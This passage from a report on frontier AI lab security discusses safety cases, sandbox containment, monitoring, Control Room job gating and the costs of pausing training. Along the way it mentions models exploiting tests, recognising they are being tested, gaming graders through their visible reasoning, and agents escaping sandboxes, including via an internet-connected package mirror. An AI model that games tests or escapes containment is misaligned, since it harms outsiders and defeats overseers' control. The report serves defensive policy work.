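For alignment, OpenAI proposes reviewing training tasks by hand and with AI agents, penalising models that exploit the test, and tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could learn to make it look good to them. For containment, OpenAI recommends repeatedly attacking the sandboxes and closing the gaps. It also recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, so that neither an agent nor a careless employee can change them.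 Monitoring should be able to pause a run automatically before it does harm.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also include written dissents, in which staff imagine how the run could go wrong, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

Suppose a developer had to write a safety case for a cyber test. The main claim might be that the test will harm nobody outside the company. The developer would support it with narrower claims:

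| Claim | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's code stays in its virtual machine | Patch records and attacks by an equally capable model | A new flaw, or a more capable checkpoint |
| Nothing the machine can contact leads to the internet | A graph of all connections and a continuous test | A change to any shared service |
| Staff or software will stop the run before serious harm | Unannounced drills, with response times | A broken sensor or an unstaffed shift |

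The last column matters most after approval, because a case can become wrong within weeks. A developer should link each condition to an alarm, so that a change to a shared service suspends the approval until somebody rechecks the claim. If OpenAI had written a case like this for ExploitGym, someone would have had to explain why a package mirror with internet access could not be used to escape the environment.

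By November, OpenAI was enforcing safety cases through Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job that uses a model as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Each job receives an identifier, which the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing output. If someone has stopped the job, or if Control Room is down, the model produces nothing. OpenAI put this check in the central software because researchers constantly change their own code and might leave it out.

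In September, OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Cases approved six weeks later are unlikely to meet aviation standards. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover a model that employees use for daily work.

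Mowshowitz considers the proposal far better than current practice but doubts that even full implementation would be enough for sufficiently advanced systems. He worries that an argument based on listing dangers and addressing each one may omit the danger that matters. He would give more people a veto, including the board and technical staff, and treat an attempted violation as an incident even if a control stopped it. The US agencies partly address the last point with their near-miss category, which covers events that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

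### What it costs

OpenAI's experience is the best public evidence of how much tighter security can delay a frontier developer's work. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days from 20 September. The pauses totaled 25 days, about 7 percent of a year, though they covered different work. In August, OpenAI said a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment research first.

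If a cluster costs $5 million a day to own and run, an 11-day halt costs $55 million unless other work can use the machines. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that lost computing time makes it harder to decide how to contain an incident. A developer should decide in advance who has the authority to accept that loss, so that the person on call doesn't have to weigh millions of dollars against an ambiguous alarm.

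Security also takes staff time and slows work. OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, and it says that safety cases and stronger evidence of alignment slow its releases. Monitoring also uses some of its computing power. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that plans that ignore the burden on staff will lead to more inertia, and recommends asking employees how security measures would change their work before choosing which to adopt.

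OpenAI caused part of this disruption by adding many of the controls late. IAPS points out that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features must be part of the original build. A developer planning a new cluster can separate work by risk level at the design stage, whereas OpenAI had to do so while hundreds of researchers waited for their jobs to resume. The pauses also followed security failures, so weak controls were partly responsible for them.

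At levels 1 and 2, the baseline is mostly affordable for small developers as well as large ones. Virtual machines, restricted downloads, short-lived tokens and time limits are standard features of cloud services or free software. As a rough guess, a ten-person laboratory might need one engineer for a month to set them up, then half a day a week, or 1 percent of the staff's working time, to maintain them.

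The objection is stronger at level 3. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, almost half of the laboratory's staff. The laboratory could instead run dangerous tests only during a 40-hour working week and pause them otherwise. A test that needs 80 hours would then take two weeks instead of about three and a half days, which is inconvenient but manageable for a small group. Such a group can't afford shielded buildings or specially designed chips, but it rarely has frontier weights of its own that would justify them.

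A laboratory that can't meet level 3 should not do level 3 work on its own machines, however good its reasons. The damage from an escaped agent falls on outsiders, as it did at Hugging Face, and is no smaller when the laboratory has a small budget. But if only a handful of large companies can test models for dangerous skills, independent researchers can't check what those companies claim. A shared test facility, paid for by governments or the large developers and open to approved outside groups, would let small laboratories do this research without building their own secure environment.
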